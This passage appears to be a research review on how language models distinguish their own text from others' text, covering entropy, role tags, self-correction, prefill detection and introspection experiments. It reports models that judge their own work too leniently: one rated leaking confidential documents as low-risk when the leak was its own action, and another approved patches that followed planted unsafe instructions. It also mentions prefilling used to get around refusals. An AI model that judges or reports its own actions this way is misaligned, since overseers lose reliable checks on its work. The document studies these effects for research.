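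So the network represents how surprising the latest token was, and this representation influences how confident its next prediction is. A model's own text could therefore lower the entropy of its predictions even if the model does not represent who wrote it. G. and Lindsey claim only that this could explain part of the effect, because they did not remove the surprise signal and check whether the entropy gap between the model's own text and other text disappeared.

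### Rotated directions for own text

Another of their findings suggests that the difference goes beyond the amount of surprise. G. and Lindsey compared the averages for surprise and entropy in base Llama on web text with those in post-trained Llama on its own chat replies, pairing groups with the same value in nats. If both models represented two nats of surprise in the same way, the paired averages would lie in the same direction from the center of their own sets. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

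The main text reports an average cosine near zero across all 80 layers, and the appendix reports values between −0.06 and −0.38 for layer 21, depending on the quantity. When the post-trained model processed web text instead, its cosines with the base model were between 0.33 and 0.74, except for one at 0.07. So post-training had not simply rotated the directions for all text.

The paper is less consistent about whether the arrangement of the averages also changed. It measures this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation and equals 1 when two sets of points have the same internal arrangement. The main text reports modest values of 0.2 to 0.5. The appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, but 0.16 for the entropy before the incoming token and 0.23 for the surprise of the token before that. If the appendix figures are right, the network kept most of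 the arrangement and rotated it. The main-text figures suggest that much of the arrangement changed as well. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The comparison between base and post-trained models also changes the model, the format and the type of text at once. As a control, G. and Lindsey kept post-trained Llama and the chat format fixed, and compared conversations containing Llama's own replies with ones where replies from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct replaced them. The directions were still nearly perpendicular. They conclude that the rotation depends mainly on whether the text is on-policy.

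This is the paper's best evidence for something more than a response to surprise, because the comparison pairs states with equal values, but those values match for only one quantity at one position. Text from a much smaller Qwen model can also differ in vocabulary, quality and average predictability, and hidden states carry information about all of these. Comparing two sets of Llama's own replies on different subjects would show how much of the rotation comes from ordinary variation in content. Testing replies from several other writers would show whether all text Llama didn't write shares one direction or the direction differs by writer.

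### Generated text as context

Low-surprise text can also make later text harder to predict. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, distinguish each token's role as something the network has to predict from its role as context for predicting what follows. To test these roles, they had GPT-2 continue human text for 32 tokens, then restored the original human text from that point on. They measured how much the inserted tokens changed the model's surprise at the first human token after them.

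| Inserted text | Average surprise of the inserted tokens | Rise in surprise at the next human token |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the model's full probabilities | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| The model's most probable token each time | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |

GPT-2's own text was much easier for it to predict than random tokens, but it disrupted the model's predictions more when human text resumed. This is probably because fluent text concentrates the model's predictions on a particular continuation, and the human text then continues differently. After random tokens, the predictions may be more spread out. If this explanation is right, the concentration produced by easily predicted text helps only when the next token comes from the same source.

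The result is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that a model continues its own text well. In their experiment, the model also wrote the continuation and could adapt it to the preceding text, whereas Yuan and colleagues fixed the continuation in advance. Prefilled text creates a similar break when someone inserts an opening that the model would not have written, although the model then writes the rest itself.

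Yuan and colleagues also trained new models on text with such insertions, placing the inserted tokens only among the prediction targets, only in the context, or in both. Generated text harmed later performance less than random tokens did when used as a target, but more when used as context. When the insertions were used as both in a GPT-2 model, average surprise on clean text rose by 0.009 nats with sampled text and by 0.028 nats with random tokens in the matching run. Generated text was therefore less harmful overall, and the model's surprise at it reflected only one of its effects.

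In a related experiment, the researchers replaced about 10% of the words in the training data with plausible but wrong ones and gave the training software their exact positions. Removing the wrong words from the loss did not help, since the model still used them as context. Adding a special vector at those positions to flag the words as unreliable undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. Flagging random positions in GPT-2 undid none of it. If the models had been able to identify the wrong words reliably from the text, flagging them should have helped little.

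A separate, smaller model had chosen the wrong words, and separate copies had written the inserted passages for the training experiments. These results therefore concern machine-written text in general and do not test how a network processes text that is on-policy for it.

### Predictability and authorship

In most ordinary conversations, a response to predictable text would look like a response to authorship, because a post-trained model's own replies are usually predictable to it. But a famous passage that a model has memorized is also highly predictable, even though models label it as text they did not write. A model sampling at a high temperature can also produce text to which it assigns low probability.

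The comparison between five models does not separate the two explanations, since each model's own answers may also have been the most predictable to it. A better test would use other models' answers that are exactly as surprising to the tested model, token by token, as its own. If entropy were still lower on its own answers, surprise at individual tokens could not be the whole explanation. The difference might still be due entirely to style, which G. and Lindsey list among the possible cues. They acknowledge that they do not know how the models produce the difference, that their prompts were simple, and that their models were well behind the most capable ones.

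One of their experiments does vary predictability while holding the author constant. Llama answered questions under eight personas, each set by an instruction at the start of the conversation, and then processed the answers under each of the same personas. Entropy was higher when the personas did not match. The view that the text makes the difference predicts this increase, because an answer written as a pirate is off-policy when the instruction specifies a scientist. A network that responded only to its own authorship would not have shown the increase, since Llama wrote all the answers.

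Entropy was lower for the default assistant persona than for any of the other matched pairs. G. and Lindsey suggest that familiarity from training adds to the effect of likelihood here, since post-training mostly weights text in the assistant's role.

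## The view that the label makes the difference: whose turn the text stands in

Post-training usually scores only the tokens in the assistant's turn. On this view, this teaches a model to process text in that turn differently from text anywhere else, whoever wrote it. The model processes its own replies this way because chat software puts them after the assistant's tag. It would process "Get a dog." the same way if a person had inserted it in the assistant's turn, but not if it appeared in the user's message.

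Role tags are part of the network's input, so a model could learn to respond very differently to the same text depending on whose turn it is in. In typical fine-tuning data, the assistant's turn contains a finished answer, which the model learns to produce and continue. The user's turn contains something to respond to, such as a question or a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern would treat words in its own turn as settled and the same words in the user's turn as open to challenge.

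### Output entropy in each turn

G. and Lindsey recorded the output entropy of five post-trained models during conversations on 30 open-ended topics. Each model played the assistant, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters played the user. Entropy was clearly lower in the assistant's turns. But a different model wrote the user's turns, so the writer changed along with the label.

In another of their experiments, post-trained Llama processed the same answers, its own and those of four other models, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without role tags. Putting the answers in the assistant's turn lowered entropy. Llama's entropy was also lower on its own answers than on the others' in all three formats, and this gap was widest in the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey conclude that the label and the text contribute independently, although the wider gap suggests that each also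 strengthens the other's effect. The format made only a modest difference for the base version of Llama, which the view predicts, since the tags get their effect from post-training.

However, moving an answer into the user's turn also changes how likely it is. "Get a dog." is a natural reply to "Which pet should I get?" but a strange thing for the user to add to the question. If "dog" has a probability of 0.7 in the assistant's turn and 0.2 in the user's, moving it raises its surprise from 0.36 to 1.61 nats. The slope that G. and Lindsey measured then predicts higher entropy after the word. The tags might therefore matter partly because they change how surprising the text is. Testing passages that are equally surprising in both turns would show whether the label has any further effect.

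### From base model to finished assistant

G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3 32B as a base model and after each of three stages of post-training. Each time, they compared the model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on answers from the five large models.

| Latest stage of training | Own answers in the assistant's turn | Own answers in the user's turn | Own answers without role tags |
|---|---|---|---|
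| Pretraining only | about the same entropy | about the same | about the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | lower entropy | higher | higher |
| Preference training | lower | lower | lower |
| Reinforcement learning | slightly lower still | lower still | lower still |

The result after supervised fine-tuning supports the view well. OLMo had lower entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers only in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats, it had higher entropy on its own answers. After preference training, entropy was lower on its own answers regardless of the label. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap, mostly outside the assistant's turn. So the label may explain how the effect began, but it can't fully explain the effect in a fully trained assistant.

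The first two stages can use text that the model did not sample, so G. and Lindsey were surprised that these stages were enough to produce the effect. They suggest that training only on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident in those turns, which would then start the cascade of low surprise and low entropy. This explanation doesn't require the model to have been trained on its own output.

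OLMo wrote new answers at each stage, so the text changed along with the model. If preference training made the answers more uniform, the model's entropy on them could fall in every format even if it used the tags in the same way. Running the model from each stage on the answers from all the other stages would test this. The experiment also covers only one series of models.

What a model learns about the assistant from training on the assistant's turn can also affect its predictions in the user's turn, despite the tags separating the two. This would be unexpected if a strict version of the view were true. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses a task in which a model predicts a coin flip in the user's turn. One side of the coin stands for a harmless task and the other for a harmful one, and post-trained models favor the harmless side. Further training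 on an assistant's bad behavior in a narrow area weakened this preference and sometimes reversed it, although the users in the training data made only ordinary requests.

### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models treat their own turn as settled, which entropy doesn't show. Tsui placed the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's and measured how often models still reached the right answer. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and "The answer is 3." appears either at the end of the user's message or as prefilled text at the start of the assistant's reply. The model corrects the mistake at some length when it is in the user's message, but stops right after it when it is in the reply.

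Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own turn but can recover from them in the user's. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning got 90.6% of easy questions right when the error was in the user's turn and 46.2% when it was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906 = 0.49, or 49%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step math problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

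The tested models had not produced these errors in their replies. In one set of problems, for instance, GPT-4.1 wrote them. The errors were only labeled as the tested model's own, so the view predicts a large blind spot. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's turn. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors models miss because of the label in ordinary use. This result doesn't show that the label matters less for models' own mistakes, though, because a model may lack the knowledge to correct many of them.

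Tsui's two conditions also differ in position. The model starts a new reply when the mistake is in the user's turn, but when the mistake is in the assistant's turn, it is already partway through a reply and may stop at any point. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate role from position. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the error stayed in the assistant's turn.

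That effect fits Tsui's explanation that typical fine-tuning data rarely shows an assistant correcting itself. In five common datasets, the median reply contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The tendency to leave errors in the assistant's turn uncorrected is therefore partly learned from how such turns usually continue in training data, and different training can weaken it.

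Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, dealt with the difference in position by asking for a check in every condition. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and later told the model to audit its work. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block of system memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, generally with 30 problems each, and used only problems where the model had not flagged the claim unprompted. In ten combinations, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. In each of the ten, the largest increase was between 23 and 93 percentage points.

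For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, Chen and colleagues also varied how the repeated claim was set apart from the surrounding text.

| Where the false claim appears | Share of explicit corrections |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Repeated inside markup that names no role | 40.0% |
| Repeated in a block of system memory | 70.0% |

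Marking off the claim without naming a role accounts for 23 of the 53 points between the first and last rows. The other 30 appeared when the system role and the word "memory" were added. The effect was smaller when a nonsense word replaced "memory", so the role tag alone does not account for all 30. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning added 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

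The label had much less effect on the final answers. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and relabeling the claim did not significantly change how often they did so. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to single out a statement in their own reasoning and reject it. They also cite earlier work in which most post-trained models favored a user's claim over an assistant's conflicting claim. So the fact that models are less likely to challenge a claim in the assistant's turn does not show that they trust it more.

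### Judging one's own work

Chen and colleagues used errors that the models had not made, so their main comparison varies the label but not the writer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied both. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate pieces of work, including code patches, for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, or the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. The rating model had written some of the patches, and other models had written the rest.

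Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own work more favorably when it was in the assistant's turn, and called this self-attribution bias. Software tests showed which patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the model's own patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones.

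Individual ratings could change much more. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Ratings became more lenient five to ten times as often as they became harsher. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an unsafe instruction planted in the code when the patch appeared as its own action. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias, whereas reasoning models in Tsui's study had little or no blind spot.

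The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 even with the patches in the assistant's turn. The plot compares these ratings with GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, so the two sets differ in which model did the rating as well as in whether it had written the patches. But when Khullar and colleagues paired many raters and writers, the largest increases again occurred mostly among models rating their own work.

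Models were not as lenient toward their own patches in the user's turn, so for code the bias required both the label and the model's own text. A shared misunderstanding between the model writing a bad patch and the same model rating it can't explain the bias by itself, because the model distinguished good patches from bad well when it rated the same patches in the baseline. Telling a model that it had written a patch in the user's turn also had little effect. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, regardless of who was named as the author.

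The label alone did have an effect in some other tasks. Ratings changed in 200 computer-use scenarios in which the models had not chosen the actions. The results are less clear for essays the models had not written. The main text reports that lenient changes were more common than harsh ones, but a ranking in the appendix lists three models as more lenient toward essays presented as their own and seven as harsher.

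These weak effects for other models' work seem to conflict with the large effects for inserted errors found by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, but the tasks may explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate a specific patch, so it did not have to find a questionable statement itself. If the assistant label mainly makes errors harder to single out, pointing the model directly to the work would remove much of the label's effect. The remaining effect would depend on something about the model's own text.

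### Turns and speakers in the hidden states

Tsui's study also provides evidence that models represent the difference between turns internally. In one Llama and one Qwen model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui compared the hidden states at an error's last token when the error was in the assistant's turn and when it was in the user's turn, then averaged the differences. Subtracting this average in layer 13 moved the assistant-turn states toward the user-turn states, and the models corrected more errors. Random vectors of the same size generally had little effect. A vector computed from one set of math problems also worked on the other problem sets.

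With stronger steering, the Llama model occasionally wrote the assistant's opening tag before correcting the error, as if the text it had just written were a user's message. The two models' later computation therefore uses information about whose turn the text is in. Adding "Wait" barely moved the states along the steering direction, so it must encourage correction in some other way.

Much of what changes during chat training appears at the template tokens, which mark turns and their boundaries. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, which breaks down the hidden states of both models into a shared list of features. Of the features found only in the chat version, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

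To test whether the template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's middle-layer states into the chat model's remaining layers, but kept the chat model's own states at those tokens. For tokens near the start of a reply, this brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific features at every position, which had closed half of the gap between the two models.

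This does not show that the tags mark text as the model's own. The tag that opens the assistant's turn comes after the user's question, so the state there can also summarize the question. Several of the chat-only features responded to harmful requests or to false statements by the user. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model. In G. and Lindsey's tests, models of about this size had no entropy advantage on their own text.

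Other studies look for representations of the speakers themselves. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines conversations in which the user and the assistant take turns describing different entities. The model kept information about these entities in separate parts of the hidden state, which the paper calls slots. One slot held an entity that the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that was the user or the assistant. The model therefore distinguished the two speakers without reserving a slot for either. A probe trained to find a permanent "assistant" signal could miss this kind of distinction.

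A model can also represent different speakers within the assistant's turn. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, asked a Qwen model to reflect on the same conversation once as the user and once as the assistant. They averaged the hidden states at the start of each kind of reflection and subtracted the assistant average from the user average. Adding this vector made the model write shorter, more casual requests and raised their average score for resemblance to real users' messages from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. The model wrote both kinds of reflection in response to instructions, so the vector captures the perspective it was adopting and is only weak evidence about the role tags.

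In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states down into features, to compare responses written as the default assistant, as a roleplay character and as a character in a story. The model generated the text in all three cases. Roleplay characters kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but story characters lacked it, so the label on the turn does not determine which speaker the model represents. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that writing style can even outweigh the role tag in a model's internal representation of who is speaking.

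## The view that intention makes the difference: comparing a text with the plan for it

A fourth view holds that the difference depends on what the network was about to write before the text appeared, which neither the text's style nor the tag around it shows. By the end of a user's question, hidden states may already carry information about the coming reply, and later positions can read that information through the key-value cache. If the reply's words don't match it, the network can treat them as text it didn't generate, even though they are in the assistant's turn. Researchers call this information a plan or an intention, but neither term here implies a conscious purpose.

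### How the comparison could work

In a blog post, kindgracekind imagines Claude producing the sentence "You're absolutely right about that!" After "absolutely", someone inserts "wrong" instead of "right". In the upper layers at "absolutely", the prediction of "right" was nearly settled. The position that processes "wrong" can attend to keys and values from those layers, which carry traces of the prediction that "wrong" contradicts.

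The post also gives reasons why this might fail. Keys and values hold only part of the information in a hidden state, and the network never receives the result of the sampling step. If several words were about equally likely, an inserted word may fit the earlier prediction as well as the sampled one.

In a toy version of the pet example, suppose a cached state at the end of "Which pet should I get?" contains the numbers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for dog, cat and rabbit. A later position builds a query with a 1 for the animal that the reply names and a 0 for the other two, then takes its dot product with the cached numbers. A reply about dogs scores 0.7 and a reply about rabbits scores 0.1. If the network treats any score below 0.15 as a mismatch, it flags only a reply about rabbits.

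In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) proposes that attention heads could compare a reply with the plan for it, with the query representing the words of the reply and the key representing the intended ones. Training could produce such a check because knowing whether recent tokens were likely helps a model predict the next ones. The check could also help a post-trained model notice prefilled text, which people often use to get around a model's refusals.

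At the word "rabbit", the check adds little information beyond surprise, since both depend on the probability of 0.1. After that word, the two differ. Once "Get a rabbit" is in the text, a sentence about hutches is unsurprising, because the model's predictions have adapted to rabbits. But the cached state at the end of the question still favors dogs, since no later token can change it. A comparison with the plan could therefore flag a long reply even if nearly all its tokens are easy to predict.

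### Evidence that plans exist

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which G. and Lindsey cite, includes a case study of rhyming in which Claude settled on the last word of a line before writing the words that lead up to it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on hidden states from the prompt and predicted properties of the entire reply, including its length, the choice of character in a story and the option that a multiple-choice answer would end with.

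A probe can succeed at this partly because replies are often predictable from the prompt. A request for a long list usually gets a long reply, so a probe that recognizes such requests can estimate length without reading a plan. This explains less well how a probe can predict the choice of a character when the prompt leaves it open. In both cases, the intention view also requires that later positions use this information.

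### Choosing a topic

G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts to look for plans. Each pair has an open prompt, such as "Think of a food", and a specific one with the same number of tokens, such as "Describe haggis". Both also ask why the topic is interesting, or a similar question. Other pairs contrast an open prompt about a sport with one about hockey, and an open prompt about a philosopher with one about Socrates.

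G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at temperature 1 from the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B. In all eight domains, the post-trained model's most common topic appeared in a larger share of replies than the base model's did, and its replies named fewer topics overall. They call the spread over topics semantic entropy, and conclude that the post-trained model commits to one topic before its first output token.

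The samples alone can't establish when the choice happens. A model with a strong preference for one food would produce the same concentrated results whether it settled on that food during the prompt or only on reaching the word. All 50 replies also start from the same tokens, and therefore from the same hidden states apart from rounding. When the replies name more than one topic, those states can't specify which one a given reply will name. They can hold a preference, like the toy plan's 0.7 for dogs, but sampling determines which topic each reply names.

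G. and Lindsey tested what happens when a reply departs from the preferred topic. They took the first few words of Llama's most probable answer to each specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them after both the specific prompt and the open one. They sampled ten continuations in each case and averaged the output entropy over tokens 6 to 300. In every domain, the post-trained model had higher entropy when these words followed the open prompt. The base model showed the reverse. One sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite result for the post-trained model, but the plot, its caption and the abstract support the result given here.

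Llama wrote the opening in both conditions, so the difference depends on whether the words suit the prompt, not on which model wrote them. G. and Lindsey interpret the result as a conflict between the text and a cached intention. But "Haggis" is also far more surprising after "Think of a food" than after "Describe haggis", and surprising tokens tend to raise entropy whether or not the model has a plan.

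The reversal in the base model seems to count against surprise as the explanation, because the model's entropy responds to excess surprise with a similar slope. However, the base model spreads its predictions over many foods, so an unusual food exceeds its expectations by less. G. and Lindsey suggest instead that the opening narrows an otherwise wide choice. This would explain why entropy is lower than with no opening, but the comparison here is with the same opening after a prompt that had already fixed the topic. Narrowing alone should shrink the difference between those two conditions without reversing it.

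Comparing the two conditions position by position could help separate the explanations. A researcher could prefill a whole paragraph about haggis after each prompt, continuing until each new token was equally surprising in both conditions. If entropy were still higher after the open prompt, the network would be responding to something other than recent surprise.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In Lindsey's experiment, the researcher intervenes on the model's states before a reply and then asks the model about that reply. The user presents a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks the model to immediately say what word it thinks of. The researcher prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's entire answer. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically say it was an accident.

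In the key condition, Lindsey adds a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, leaving the visible conversation unchanged. He computed the vector by recording the hidden states at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

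In the toy plan, adding 2 to the entry for rabbits changes the cached numbers to (0.7, 0.2, 2.1), so a reply about rabbits scores 2.1 instead of 0.1. Adding 2 to the entry for cats would leave that reply's score at 0.1.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs, each with a sentence and a word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer disowned the word. Several controls rule out simple explanations.

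| Condition | What it tests | Result for Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | How often the model disowns the word by default | It usually does |
| Vector for the prefilled word, at the sentence | Whether earlier states affect the answer | It disowns the word less often |
| Vector for a random other word, at the sentence | Whether any disturbance has this effect | The reduction depends on the matching word |
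| Vector for the prefilled word, at the follow-up question | Whether having the concept active later is enough | No similar reduction |

Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence while the vector was present. The effect was strongest when the vector was injected slightly more than halfway through the layers. In two other experiments, Lindsey asked the model directly about injected concepts, and the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. Injecting at that layer had no effect on whether Opus 4.1 disowned the word. Lindsey infers that the tasks rely on different mechanisms.

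The study covers nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and variants trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many others showed smaller ones. The paper plots these rates without stating the numbers. For each model, it uses the largest reduction across all layers and five injection strengths, with 50 trials in each setting. The best of so many settings will often show some reduction by chance, so the small effects in weaker models are less convincing than the large ones. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, so newer models may behave differently.

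Lindsey considers two ways a model could decide whether it meant to write a word. It could work out again from the sentence what it would have said, or it could retrieve the prediction it had already formed. He concludes that Opus 4 and 4.1 rely on earlier internal states, and he calls the information in those states the models' prior "intentions". But he also describes a spectrum between these two methods, in which the model could attend to any representation from the raw words to a finished prediction.

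Much of that spectrum remains possible because the injected vector changes the states at the sentence itself, before the tag that opens the reply. A network that worked out its answer again at the follow-up question would also attend to these altered states, and might then associate "bread" with the sentence. The copying check shows that the words were preserved, but a model can repeat a sentence correctly while its later layers associate it with something else. The experiment is good evidence that internal states, and not only the visible text, determine the answer, but weaker evidence that those states contain a plan.

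The answers may also depend on how the question is phrased. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question after harmful prefills and got very different results when they asked about tampering instead.

### Replacing the question in the cache

G. and Lindsey used activation patching instead of adding a vector. They told post-trained Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had prefilled the start of its reply. It had to answer the user's question, look for signs of prefilling and end with a verdict. The instructions suggested looking for unnatural phrasing and abrupt changes of style.

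The researchers overwrote the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair, either while the model was answering or after it had finished.

| | Inducing a false report | Suppressing a true report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the text | "Think of a food" | "Think of a food" |
| Start of the reply | Llama's own, with no prefill | Prefilled with "Haggis is" |
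| Cached states inserted | From "Describe haggis" | From "Describe haggis" |
| Verdict before the patch | Not prefilled | Prefilled, with probability 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Verdict after the patch | Prefilled, in 8 of 8 domains at some onset | Probability of "prefilled" below 0.01 in four of five domains and 0.16 in the other |

For the suppression test, G. and Lindsey used only the five domains where a short prefill reliably triggered detection. Chemical elements was the exception after the patch. In the other direction, patching from the first generated token produced a false report in only five of the eight domains, and the count of eight includes any domain where at least one onset worked. A caption in the paper says the verdict flips at every onset in the tested range, which doesn't fit these counts.

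Any damage to the cache might lead a model to report that something was wrong. This could explain some of the false reports, but not the second column, where the same kind of patch made the model stop reporting a prefill. Since patching could both cause and stop these reports, they must depend on how the content of the patched states relates to the reply.

### Whether detection depends on surprise

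G. and Lindsey conclude that the model's explicit verdict relies on a different mechanism from the one by which surprise affects output entropy. They base this on timing and on where the relevant information lies in the hidden states.

The patch works even when the researchers apply it after the answer is complete. By then, the network has already computed its states at every word of the answer, using the original prompt. Any record of surprise in those states stays the same, yet the verdict changes. The verdict therefore can't depend only on a record of how unexpected the words were when the network processed them. G. and Lindsey infer that the network compares the answer with the question when it produces the verdict.

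In their other test, they computed the difference, at each layer, between what attention retrieved from the original cache and what it retrieved from the patched one. They split this difference into a part that lies along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy and a part perpendicular to them. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the perpendicular part reproduced the patch's full effect.

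This shows that the information retrieved from the user's tokens is not itself a surprise signal, as expected, since the useful information there is presumably something like "haggis". The network must still compare that information with the reply, and the result of the comparison could be a form of surprise. The perpendicular part enters through attention, but later computation could turn it into activity along the surprise directions before the verdict. Researchers could test this by removing those directions from the hidden states at every position where the model analyzes its answer and checking whether the patch still changes the verdict.

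The timing result is therefore the stronger of the two. It rules out a verdict based only on surprise recorded while the network processed the reply. When asked, the network might still compute a new measure of how unlikely the reply was.

### A plan or a different question

The patch changes more than the plan. Any position that attends to the user's message now retrieves the states of "Describe haggis", so if Llama has written about pizza, its answer no longer fits the apparent question. A person who saw the question about haggis followed by a reply about pizza would also suspect tampering, without knowing what the writer had planned.

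The same explanation covers the suppressed reports. "Haggis is" is an odd way to start an answer to "Think of a food", because it doesn't present haggis as the model's choice. In the paper's sample reply without a prefill, Llama begins by announcing its choice. After the patch, the question appears to be about haggis, so the opening fits. In both directions, then, the network could reach its verdict by checking the answer against the question.

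Each of the specific prompts names its topic, so this explanation is hard to rule out. When G. and Lindsey copy the cached states of "Describe haggis", they copy the states at the word "haggis". They describe the copied information as the model's intent, but it may be only the subject of the prompt.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the plan while keeping the meaning of the question. Suppose Llama usually chooses pizza after "Think of a food" and sushi after "Pick any food". A reply about pizza answers both equally well. If researchers replaced the cached states of the first prompt with those of the second, Llama's judgment of the pizza reply should change if it compares the reply with its plan, but not if it checks the reply against the question. They could also ask Llama to repeat the user's question after the patch, as Lindsey did with the sentence. If Llama repeated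 "Describe haggis", the patch would have changed its reading of the question.

The researchers could also steer the model toward sushi by changing only the states at the tag that opens the reply, leaving the question's states unchanged. The tag's states may also summarize the question, so this test is less clean, but it would intervene closer to where the model forms the first words of the reply.

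Explicit verdicts can also rest on cues unrelated to plans. In one sample transcript, Llama correctly detects a prefill and explains that the first sentence is more poetic than its usual tone. That explanation may not describe the computation behind the verdict. But in controlled tests, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that whether models called a prefill foreign depended mainly on a mismatch in style.

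### The dispute about introspection

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey tells a model that he can inject thoughts into its network, adds a concept vector on some trials, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to detect one when there was none. Other researchers have questioned what such reports show, and their objections are relevant to authorship because the experiment with prefilled words uses the same vectors.

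Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the yes-or-no test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a strong injection at the first layer tested, the model appeared to detect it with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

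A bias toward answering "yes" can't help a model locate an injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections with up to 83% accuracy. The model could do both only when the injections were in early layers. So even this small model could use information about a disturbance in its states, although the yes-or-no test had not shown this.

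Lindsey had run a similar check with unrelated questions on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the objection may apply only to smaller models. The objection also explains the results on prefilled words poorly. If any injection made a model more likely to agree that it meant a word, a vector for a random word would work as well as the matching one. G. and Lindsey's patching adds no concept vector.

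In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) accept that models can detect that a concept was injected but doubt that models can identify it. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept.

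Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce false claims. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It still made such false claims less often than it reported injected thoughts at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection is real.

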